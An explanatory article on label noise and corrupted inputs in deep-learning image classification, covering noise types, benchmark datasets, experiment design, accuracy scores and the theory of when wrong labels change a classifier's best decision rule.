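# Label noise and corrupted inputs in deep learning: how injected training errors reduce classification accuracy

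## Wrong labels and distorted inputs in training data

Label noise and input noise are errors in the examples used to train a machine-learning system to classify things. Label noise means an intact example has the wrong category name, while input noise means the example itself is damaged but its category name is correct. Researchers measure the harm by adding errors to a trusted dataset at a chosen rate, training a system on it, and counting how often the system correctly classifies new, undamaged examples. In deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, these experiments mostly use images.

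A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures common in this research, the list has ten classes, including "cat" and "dog". Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* explains that the file stores each picture as one number for the label (3 for a cat, 5 for a dog), followed by 3,072 numbers for the pixels (32 rows of 32, each with a red, a green and a blue value). The classifier learns from the training set, which in CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of these pairs of label and picture. Accuracy is the share of inputs in a separate test set, here 10,000 pairs, for which the classifier returns the right label. The test set plays no part in training because a classifier could score perfectly on stored examples and still fail on every new photograph.

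A deep network is a classifier built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer yields one probability for each class. Training means finding good weights. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the goal as minimising the average loss over the N training examples:

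(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is a loss function, a number that grows the more the output differs from the label. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the batch's loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch.

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the recorded label. Suppose a half-trained network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". If the label is "dog", the loss is about 0.1 and the weights barely change. If the label is wrongly recorded as "cat", the loss is about 3, and the next update shifts the weights towards predicting "cat" for this photograph. The formula cannot distinguish a wrong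 label from a correct label on a difficult image.

A distorted input contributes to the same sum, but its label is correct. For example, a photograph labeled "dog" may be so blurred or speckled that little of the dog remains visible. The update then associates "dog" with the blur, or with whatever accidental pattern the speckle contains.

### Where the errors come from

Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, trace wrong labels to four sources. The labeller may have too little information, as when some of a patient's test results are unknown. Labellers, expert or not, make mistakes. Some tasks are subjective. Specialists who read electrocardiograms, for example, seldom agree exactly where a signal pattern begins and ends. Some errors are clerical, such as accidentally clicking the button that reports an email as spam.

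Expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so the builders of large datasets often use less reliable sources. They buy labels from non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, or take them from the text around an image on the web, where a photograph of a dog on a cat shelter's page can be labelled "cat". *Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) also attributes errors to tiredness, routine and hurried inspection by human labellers, and to the automated mining of search engines and social media. *Enabling Smart Data* (2017) notes that automatic taggers raise the chance of a wrong label, and it also counts identical inputs with different labels as label noise. More recently, the labeller may be a large language model, which *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) lists alongside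 the older sources.

Input corruption usually starts with equipment. Sáez cites measurement errors in sensors and limits of the transmission medium. For photographs, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor noise, poor lighting, motion blur, objects that block the view, and compression. Tables of records can have empty fields, swapped values, or entries in the wrong unit, such as a height in inches in a column of centimetres.

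Data poisoning differs from all of these because an attacker chooses the errors. Frénay and Verleysen treat label noise as a random process and leave malicious mislabelling out of their survey. An attacker can mislabel the examples where errors do the most damage, so an attack could reduce accuracy more than random errors do.

### Kinds of label noise

Sáez observes that injecting errors requires deciding which examples to alter and what to replace the original values with. The standard types of label noise differ in how much these two choices depend on the example.

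Frénay and Verleysen describe symmetric noise as a biased coin flip that determines whether a label will be wrong, followed, if it is, by the roll of a fair die with one face for each remaining class. With K classes and a noise rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each other class with probability δ/(K − 1). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs. At a noise rate of 20%, about 1,000 of them receive a wrong label, spread evenly over the other nine classes, so roughly as many dogs are labeled "truck" as "cat".

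Human annotators don't confuse dogs with trucks. Class-conditional noise allows for this by letting the probabilities depend on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which is likelier to receive the label "cat" than the label "fish". The usual way to write such noise down is a transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. Here is an invented one for three animals:

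| True class | Recorded as "cat" | Recorded as "dog" | Recorded as "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probability of a correct label. Of 1,000 dogs, 280 are labeled "cat" and 20 are labeled "fish". If the three animals are equally common, the overall noise rate is 20%, the average of 28%, 30% and 2%. Symmetric noise is a special case of class-conditional noise. At the same overall rate, it would put 0.80 in every diagonal cell and 0.10 everywhere else, spreading the errors evenly across the classes instead of concentrating them in cats and dogs.

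Zhang and colleagues distinguish the transition matrix from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each true class given the recorded label. With 1,000 photographs of each animal and the rates in the table above, 1,010 images would have the label "cat", of which 280 would be dogs and 10 would be fish, so a "cat" label would be wrong about 29% of the time.

Pair noise, an extreme form, gives every mislabelled example in a class the same wrong label, so that all mislabelled dogs are labelled "cat". *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes these wrong labels as visually plausible rather than arbitrary.

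Researchers use the terms for label noise inconsistently. Sáez found that "symmetric" can refer to the procedure described here or to one that redraws the label from all the classes, including the true one. With the second procedure, a nominal noise rate of 20% on ten classes makes only 18% of labels wrong. "Asymmetric" has referred to different error rates for different classes, unequal probabilities among the wrong labels, and flips in only one direction.

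Class-conditional noise assigns every image in a class the same probability of a given wrong label. In instance-dependent noise, that probability also varies with the individual image. If one dog photograph in ten is a dark silhouette that annotators label as a cat half the time, and they mislabel the rest as cats only 2% of the time, a transition matrix would record the average rate of 0.068 for every dog. It would not show that nearly three quarters of the errors fall in a tenth of the photographs. Frénay and Verleysen expect errors to concentrate among examples that resemble another class, and among rare kinds of examples, where the labeller has few earlier cases to go on.

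In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create label noise by distorting an image by a known amount, running a varied pool of trained classifiers on it and averaging their predicted probabilities to obtain a new, uncertain label. In one example, they lower the contrast of a dog photograph step by step until the fur, snout and ears fade, leaving only an outline that looks like a black cat. In another, random specks close the gaps in a handwritten 5 and turn it into a plausible 8. In both cases the input distortion causes the label error, and independent label flips cannot reproduce this dependence.

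The transition matrix does not cover images that belong to none of the dataset's classes, such as a photograph of a wolf in a dataset whose only classes are cat, dog and fish. Every available label for such an image is wrong. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) calls this kind of error open-set noise. Flipping labels in a clean dataset cannot create it, because every image there belongs to a listed class.

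### Kinds of input distortion

Researchers have studied errors in inputs less than errors in labels. Sáez reviewed 72 procedures for injecting errors, of which 54 alter only labels, 16 alter only inputs and two alter both.

Additive Gaussian noise simulates a noisy sensor. For each pixel value, the experimenter draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it. Every value changes, most only slightly. The width of the curve, measured by its standard deviation σ, sets the strength of the noise.

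Salt-and-pepper noise sets some pixels to the darkest or brightest possible value and leaves most unchanged. It imitates sensor faults and bits that flip in transmission. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues replace 5%, 10% or 20% of the pixels, half with each extreme. The 20% setting replaces about 205 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

Pixel replacement is a more general version, in which the new value can fall anywhere in the permitted range. Sáez describes two drastic variants for images. One replaces the whole photograph with random values that have the same mean and variance as the original images. The other shuffles the pixels, using a different random order for each image. Shuffling a photograph of a dog keeps the colours but destroys the shapes, so a network cannot learn from the dog's legs or ears.

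Blur removes detail without adding anything random. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, giving nearer pixels more weight along a bell curve. Edges and textures disappear before large shapes do. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues use it to simulate an out-of-focus or moving camera, with widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels, which is a lot of blur for an image only 32 pixels across. Islam and colleagues use a wider set of corruptions that also includes rotation, fog, snow and JPEG compression artefacts.

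Missing values matter most in tables, where the reason a value is missing matters as much as its absence. If someone loses the sheet of paper with a hospital patient's blood pressure reading, the loss has nothing to do with the patient, and statisticians call the value missing completely at random. If nurses measure young patients less often, the gap depends on age, another recorded field, and the value is missing at random. If the device fails on very high readings, the gap depends on the missing reading itself, and the value is missing not at random. Frénay and Verleysen adapted this scheme to classify label noise: symmetric noise is "noisy completely at random", class-conditional noise is "noisy at random", and instance-dependent noise is "noisy not at random". In an image, the nearest equivalent to a missing value is a block of dead pixels that the camera records as zeros.

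### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Three image collections supply most of the experiments on deep networks.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Images for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (contest set) | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test |

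MNIST is the easiest of these datasets. LeCun, Cortes and Burges (*The MNIST Database*) took half the training digits from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. Even a linear classifier gets 88% of the test digits right.

CIFAR-10's creators took its images from a much larger collection scraped from the web and relabelled them because the original labels were unreliable. Each class has 6,000 images, and the classes do not overlap. For example, neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of images spread over 100 classes, with 500 training images in each, so a network has far fewer correct examples of each class to learn from.

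The full ImageNet database holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. Its builders used Mechanical Turk workers for part of the labelling (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Experiments normally use the 1,000-class subset from an annual contest. This subset has not changed since 2012 and has between 732 and 1,300 training images per class. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Experimenters treat the original labels of all these datasets as correct when they add errors, although MNIST and ImageNet both already contain some annotation mistakes.

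## How an error-injection experiment is designed and scored

Experiments with injected errors follow much the same procedure whether the errors are in the labels or in the inputs. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used it to study label noise on MNIST, with a small network of about 670,000 adjustable weights. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used it for distorted inputs on CIFAR-10. Both followed roughly these steps:

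1. Start from a clean dataset and set the test part aside. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also split the 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation, that is, for decisions during training such as when to stop.
2. Choose the kind of error and a list of rates, including zero. Baygorrea and Gomes flipped 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the labels. Input distortion has a strength as well as a rate, so Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues combined nine shares of distorted images with three strengths.
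3. Corrupt the training examples with a fixed random seed. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so anyone who reuses it gets exactly the same errors.
4. Train the network on the corrupted copy.
5. Choose the stopping point. Training runs for many epochs, or full passes through the training set, and accuracy can change greatly from one epoch to another.
6. Test the chosen network on clean data.
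7. Repeat with new seeds at every rate. Both studies made ten runs per setting.
8. Plot the mean accuracy against the noise rate, with its spread. This is the accuracy curve.

The seed for the errors should be independent of the seed for the network's starting weights. In their main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes tied the two together, so low accuracy in a run could come from either the errors or the starting weights. To separate the two effects, they added nine runs that combined each of three sets of errors with each of three sets of starting weights. Experiments also need repeated runs. With 40% of labels wrong, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across the ten seeds, so a single run could not reveal a one-point difference between two networks.

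In step 3, some experimenters corrupt each label with a fixed probability, and others corrupt an exact number of labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses the first method. *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2015) uses the second, changing exactly 10% of the labels. The difference is negligible on 50,000 images, but one dataset in the second study has only 150 flowers, 120 of them for training. Corrupting each of those 120 labels with 10% probability could easily produce 9 or 15 wrong labels instead of 12.

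Instance-dependent noise also needs some model of which images are confusing. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) train a network on clean images from the test set and run it on each training image. They remove the true class from the predicted probabilities, rescale the rest, and draw the wrong label from those, so errors tend to fall on the classes the image most resembles. Each image has its own chance of an error, drawn from a bell curve around the target rate. Training on the test set keeps the network from memorising the training labels, but it also lets some information about the test images into the corrupted labels.

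For input noise, step 6 also involves a choice between clean and distorted test data. *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a guide by the SCI2S research group at the University of Granada, allows either, depending on the purpose of the study. Clean test data measures how much the damaged training images harmed the network, while distorted test data measures whether they prepared it for damaged images in use.

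### Replacing good examples or adding bad ones

Flipping a label both adds a wrong example and removes a right one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) separated these effects by keeping the whole clean set and adding randomly labelled examples to it. The dilution ratio, α, is the number of randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one.

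At α = 4, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images keeps its original label and is also added four times with random labels, which makes 250,000 examples. A tenth of the 200,000 random labels are correct by chance, so 70,000 labels are correct and 72% are wrong. Flipping 72% of the labels in the original set gives the same proportion of wrong labels but leaves only 14,000 correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues report that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones, so adding mislabeled examples (dilution) produces a much flatter accuracy curve than flipping labels (replacement). Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as label noise increased, while Rolnick and colleagues found networks robust to massive noise. Jiang and colleagues attribute the conflict to a small difference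 in how the two groups generated errors.

Most of the added examples in the dilution experiments were repeats. The same photograph appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones, so no network could match all of these labels. To check whether the repeats mattered, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits and drew the noisy examples either from the same digits or from the rest of the dataset. Accuracy was essentially identical in both cases.

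The appropriate design depends on the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Replacement represents a fixed collection of images with careless labellers, where each mistake leaves one fewer correctly labelled image. Dilution represents the situation of a team that already has good data and can scrape any amount of bad data from the web.

### Three ways to state a noise rate

The two procedures that go by the name "symmetric" produce different shares of wrong labels from the same stated rate. With K classes, redrawing from all of them with probability p makes p(K − 1)/K of the labels wrong, and flipping to one of the others makes exactly p wrong. With dilution the share is α(K − 1)/((1 + α)K). For ten classes:

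| Convention | Stated amount | Labels actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from all ten classes | p = 40% | 36% |
| Redraw from all ten classes | p = 100% | 90% |
| Flip to one of the other nine | p = 40% | 40% |
| Flip to one of the other nine | p = 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | α = 1 | 45% |
| Dilution | α = 10 | 82% |
| Dilution | α = 100 | 89% |

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues select each label with probability p and redraw it from all classes, including the true one. Jiang and colleagues flip selected labels only to other classes, so that p is the exact noise rate whatever the number of classes. The two conventions differ most when there are few classes. With two classes, redrawing at p = 40% makes only 20% of the labels wrong, while with ImageNet's 1,000 the conventions nearly agree. Ma and colleagues mix the two, describing their symmetric noise as a choice among all classes, including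 the true one, but giving each class a probability of η/(k − 1) for noise rate η and k classes, which is correct only for flips to other classes.

Raising the dilution ratio α from 10 to 100 increases the share of wrong labels only from 82% to 89%, because random labels from ten classes can never be more than 90% wrong. The correct label's lead over each wrong label shrinks much more, from about 9 percentage points (18% versus 9%) to 1 point (10.9% versus 9.9%).

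The two conventions differ most at 100% noise. Redrawing every label at random leaves no information about the true class, and Baygorrea and Gomes measured a clean-test accuracy of 10.1% on MNIST, about the same as guessing. Flipping every label to a different class does leave information, because each label rules out one class. The network learned to avoid the true class, so its accuracy was 0.5%. A network can therefore learn from completely flipped labels, so they are not a substitute for random ones.

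Error rates for distorted inputs are ambiguous too. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues use 10% to mean that one image in ten is damaged. In the SCI2S recipe, 10% means that a tenth of the values in every column of a table are wrong. If a table has 20 columns and the errors in each fall independently, about 88% of its rows contain at least one error.

### Errors drawn once or at every pass

Most experiments corrupt the data once, before training. A photograph of a dog labelled "truck" keeps that label in every epoch, so the network can eventually memorise it as a truck. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues say their networks could start to fit random labels after several passes through the training set because the labels stayed the same.

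If the experimenter redraws the errors at every epoch, the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise for any image. Suppose there are ten classes, training lasts 200 epochs, and each label has a 40% chance of being changed to one of the other nine at random. Each image then appears about 120 times with its true label and about nine times with each wrong one, although the network sees as many wrong labels per epoch as it would with fixed errors.

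Gündel and Maier (2019), in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, compared fixed and redrawn label flips on 800 chest X-rays, which a network had to sort into those with and without tuberculosis. They scored the network by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.924 with clean labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, it scored 0.809 with fixed flips and 0.888 with redrawn flips. With 40% flipped, the scores were 0.791 and 0.905.

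At 50% the order reversed, with fixed flips scoring 0.775 and redrawn flips 0.639. Neither number should be far above 0.5, because flipping half the labels in a two-class task destroys all the information in them. The test set had only 160 images, and the experimenters picked the best epoch using clean validation labels, so chance and this selection may explain part of the excess. The gaps at 30% and 40% are in the expected direction but come from small samples.

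Some researchers redraw label errors during training to make memorisation harder. *Noisy Concurrent Training for Efficient Learning under Label Noise* (2020) describes assigning random labels to some examples in each batch, and doing so more often later in training, when networks tend to memorise. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that, for data with a weak signal, random label noise during training limits the memorisation of noise while the network still learns the signal. Researchers also commonly redraw input distortions to improve a network. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues list noise injection, along with random cropping and flipping, among the common ways to make networks generalise better. A study that redraws its errors may therefore measure the effect of a training aid, and its results are not comparable with those from fixed errors.

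### The stopping point and the validation labels

Peak accuracy is the best clean-test accuracy at any epoch, and final accuracy is the accuracy when training ends. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs of 200 epochs, they differed hugely:

| MNIST labels flipped | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
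| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

The network learned to recognise digits before it fitted the wrong labels. Under label noise, accuracy peaked between the third and sixth epochs, and the network began memorising the wrong labels at around the tenth to twelfth. Peak accuracy shows what the network can learn with early stopping, while final accuracy shows the damage from continued training. An accuracy curve is of little use unless it states which of the two it plots.

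Peak accuracy also slightly overstates the network's performance. Finding the best epoch requires the clean accuracy at every epoch, and if researchers use the same test images to pick the epoch and to score it, the score partly reflects luck. To avoid this when they compared stopping rules, Baygorrea and Gomes split the test set and used one half to choose an epoch and the other to score it.

Outside the laboratory there may be no clean labels with which to choose an epoch. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, object that researchers usually evaluate methods for noisy crowd labels either with default settings or with settings tuned on correct validation labels, which is often unrealistic. The alternative is a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training set. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show why this can work. For symmetric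 noise at rate η and K classes, the error rate measured on noisy labels is

noisy error = η + clean error × (1 − Kη/(K − 1))

With ten classes and η = 40%, a network with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error of 42.8%, and a network with a clean error of 20% has a noisy error of 51.1%. Noisy error overstates clean error but ranks networks in the same order, so the epoch with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. This holds for any symmetric noise below 90% if the validation set is large enough.

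The required validation set size grows quickly with the noise rate. At η = 80%, the same two networks have noisy errors of 80.6% and 82.2%. Random variation on 500 validation images is about 1.8 points, enough to hide the difference. Baygorrea and Gomes's results fit this calculation. With 80% of labels flipped, choosing the epoch on 500 noisy validation images gave accuracy 3.8 points below the best epoch's, and using 5,000 images reduced the gap to 0.8 points. At noise rates up to 60%, the gap with 500 images was at most half a point.

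For pair noise the guarantee fails. For example, 40% of each class might receive the label of one partner class. Network A is wrong on 10% of images and never confuses partners. Network B is wrong on 20% and picks the partner class every time it is wrong. The noisy error is 46% for A and 44% for B, so the worse network scores better on noisy validation data. In practice the method often still works. Toner and Storkey found it effective across several datasets and noise types. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with pair noise, choosing the epoch on 1,000 noisy images lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on MNIST and 2.0 on a similar dataset of clothing pictures, while training to the end lost 18 to 20 points.

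### Tuning at each noise level

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the best value depends on the noise. Rolnick and colleagues found that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 did best on clean data with a learning rate of 1, but training at that rate became unstable once they added noisy labels. Their explanation is that the updates from randomly labelled examples in a batch roughly cancel out, leaving a weak signal from the correctly labelled ones that requires smaller steps.

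They therefore trained networks with learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 at every noise level in their main experiments and kept the best. Jiang and colleagues also searched for each method's best settings at every level, and warn that this search can determine whether a method looks good or bad. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues changed no settings when they switched from true to random labels.

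If the training settings stay fixed as errors are added, the accuracy curve combines the damage from the errors with the damage from settings that no longer suit the data. This is the right measure for someone who doesn't know that their data are noisy. Retuning the settings comes closer to measuring how much a network can still learn from the corrupted data, but it usually relies on clean labels to choose the best settings, and the owner of a noisy dataset may not have any. Retuning nearly always flattens the curve, so it is unfair to compare a retuned network with one that kept its original settings.

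### Scoring the loss of accuracy

Suppose that a network on ten equally common classes scores 93% after clean training and 79% after training with some injected noise. Four scores describe the fall:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 93 − 79 | 14 points |
| Relative loss of accuracy | (93 − 79) / 93 | 15.1% |
| Equalized loss of accuracy | (100 − 79) / 93 | 22.6% |
| Loss corrected for guessing | (93 − 79) / (93 − 10) | 16.9% |

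The absolute drop in accuracy is the easiest measure to read and obscures the least. Relative loss divides this drop by the starting accuracy, so a 14-point fall counts for more in a network that started with lower accuracy. But relative loss can make a classifier that guesses at random look perfectly robust. Sáez and colleagues give the example of random guessing between two equally common classes, which scores 50% with or without noise and so has a relative loss of zero.

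The equalized loss is meant to fix this. It measures how far accuracy falls below 100% instead of below the network's own clean accuracy, and it equals the relative loss plus a penalty for imperfect clean accuracy. Here the penalty is 7/93, or 7.5%, so the equalized loss is 15.1% + 7.5% = 22.6%. The random guesser now has an equalized loss of 100%.

The choice of score can change which classifier ranks higher. Sáez and colleagues added 10% label noise to a small dataset of glass samples and trained two older kinds of classifier, a decision tree and a support vector machine. The tree's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 64.5%, and the support vector machine's from 71.4% to 65.2%. The tree had the lower relative loss, at 2.4% against 8.7%, but the support vector machine had the lower equalized loss, at 49% against 54%, and was still slightly more accurate on the noisy data.

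But equalized loss reflects more than the damage from noise. It is above zero even without noise, and when two networks end at the same accuracy, the one that fell further gets the better score. A second network that dropped from 85% to 79% would have an equalized loss of 24.7%, worse than the first network's 22.6%, although it lost only six points. The absolute drop and the clean accuracy together show more clearly how much errors reduce accuracy.

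Correcting for guessing matters when the number of classes varies. A network that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time, so only 83 of the 93 points reflect learning, and the noise removed 14 of those 83, or 17%. On a two-class task, the same fall from 93% to 79% would be a loss of 14 out of 43 points, or 33%. With 1,000 classes, the loss would be 15%, almost the same as the uncorrected relative loss.

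All four scores depend on when training stops. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment with 40% of labels flipped, the relative loss in the same runs is 2% for peak accuracy and 33% for final accuracy.

### What injected errors can establish

The experimenter changes the labels but keeps the images, network and training procedure the same, so a difference in accuracy larger than the scatter between seeds must come from the labels. Repeating the experiment at several error rates gives the size of the effect, which no study of a single flawed dataset can do. When wrong labels replace correct ones, the effect includes the loss of correct examples. One way to isolate the harm from the wrong labels is to delete the corrupted examples, train on the rest, and compare the accuracies.

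Zero on the horizontal axis means no injected errors, but benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet already contain some wrong labels. If 5% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% to other classes would make about 24% wrong. The size and shape of the accuracy drop can also vary with the network and dataset. Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one kind of network, two small datasets and synthetic noise.

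The experiment cannot show that real errors do the same harm as injected ones at the same rate. Jiang and colleagues argue that synthetic label flips come from an artificial distribution, whereas mislabelled images from the web tend to resemble the class they are labelled as and may belong to no class in the dataset. To vary the rate of these real errors, they first had to find out which web labels were wrong, so they collected about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images.

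## What mathematics predicts when labels are wrong

A clear photograph of a dog shows a dog with probability close to 1. A dark silhouette might show a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4. The Bayes classifier picks the most likely class for each input, and no other classifier has a lower error rate.

A photograph belongs to a given class with probability p, and its recorded label names that class with probability q. The two probabilities are equal when labels are clean, but label noise makes them differ, and a learner can estimate only q, however many examples it has. Given unlimited data, the noise does not reduce classification accuracy as long as each photograph's most probable label is also its most probable class.

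### Symmetric noise keeps the order of the classes

Take K classes and symmetric noise at rate d. A photograph can get the label "dog" in two ways. Either it shows a dog and the label stayed correct, which has probability p(1 − d), or it shows something else and the flip happened to land on "dog", which has probability (1 − p) × d/(K − 1). Adding the two gives

q = p(1 − dK/(K − 1)) + d/(K − 1)

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same formula. The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the classes keep the same order as long as the factor is positive, which is when d is below (K − 1)/K. That threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

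With ten classes and d = 0.4, the factor is 0.556 and the constant is 0.044. A clear dog photograph gets the label "dog" with probability 0.6 and each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.044, so the true class is still the most likely label even though 40% of the labels are wrong. For the silhouette, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.6 to 0.378 and that of "cat" from 0.4 to 0.267. Dog still leads, but by 0.111 instead of 0.2.

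At d = 0.9 the factor is zero, so every label has probability 0.1 and the labels contain no information about the true class. Above 0.9 the factor is negative and the true class becomes the least likely label. This is why Baygorrea and Gomes's network learned to avoid the true class when every MNIST label was flipped.

### Uneven noise can move the decision boundary

Under class-conditional noise, the label probabilities of a clear dog photograph are the "dog" row of the transition matrix. The correct label is still the most probable one if "dog" is the largest entry in that row. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that this condition on every row is necessary and sufficient when each input belongs to one class with certainty.

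The tolerable noise rate depends on how many classes the errors are spread across. If a fraction d of a class's labels are wrong and fall evenly on s other classes, the true label has probability 1 − d and each of the others has d/s. The true label is therefore the most probable as long as d is below s/(s + 1). With ten classes and errors spread over all nine others, this limit is 90%. With errors spread over two other classes, it is 67%. Under pair noise, where all errors fall on one other class, it is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

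Label noise is more likely to change the best prediction when an input is ambiguous. Suppose annotators label 40% of dogs as cats and never mislabel a cat. A photograph that is a cat with probability 0.2 then has the label "cat" with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the best rule for the recorded labels classifies it as a cat, although it is four times as likely to be a dog. Zhu and colleagues show that only noise that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes leaves the best rule unchanged for every possible dataset.

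*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 result by Lugosi for two classes with flip rates α and β, both below one half. With unlimited data, a learner that ignores the noise has an error rate at most 1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β)) times the lowest possible. This factor is 1.1 for flip rates of 28% and 30%, and 5 for rates of 0% and 40%. If the lowest possible error is zero, the learner reaches zero error with unlimited data even when the flip rates are unequal.

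Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove for two classes that if the flip rate depends only on the input, a method that learns the best rule for the noisy labels also learns the best rule for the clean ones. This follows from the formula above, because the order of the two classes at each input stays the same as long as the flip rate there is below one half. The guarantee can fail when the flip rate depends on both the input and the true class.

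For example, suppose the only information about an animal is its snout length on a scale from 0 to 10, all lengths are equally common, and the probability that the animal is a dog is the length divided by 10. The best rule classifies animals above 5 as dogs and is wrong 25% of the time. Now suppose annotators mistake 40% of the dogs with lengths between 5 and 7 for cats and make no other errors. At length 6, 60% of the animals are dogs but only 36% are labeled "dog", so the best rule for the recorded labels classifies them as cats. The same happens at every length between 5 and 7, which moves the boundary from 5 to 7. Only 4.8% of the labels are wrong, but the rule's error rate on the true classes rises to 29%. Symmetric flips at the same 4.8% rate would have left the boundary at 5.

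More data of this kind only makes the learner more certain that the boundary is at 7. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that sees only the noisy labels has an extra error of at least (K − 1)/K times the share of inputs for which the best rule for noisy labels differs from the best rule for clean labels.

Oyen and colleagues found that label errors far from the class boundaries do more damage than errors near them, where annotators hesitate. They trained a small network on artificial points in a plane, with 100 training points per class, and compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip. Flipping the labels of the points farthest from any boundary to their next most likely class did the most harm, lowering accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. Errors deep inside a class can create a new boundary there, whereas errors near an existing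 boundary can only shift it a little.

### How many more examples noisy labels require

With limited data the noise has a price even when the best rule stays the same. Learning theorists calculate the price as the number of examples that a learner needs to find, with high probability, a rule whose error is below some target. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the results for two classes. They rest on different assumptions about how the errors arise:

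- Random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, flips every label with the same probability d, which must be below one half. This is symmetric noise with two classes.
- Massart noise flips labels at a rate that varies from input to input but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half.
- Malicious noise lets an adversary act on each example with a fixed probability. In the milder version, malicious classification noise, the adversary may change only the label. In the full version the adversary may replace the input as well.

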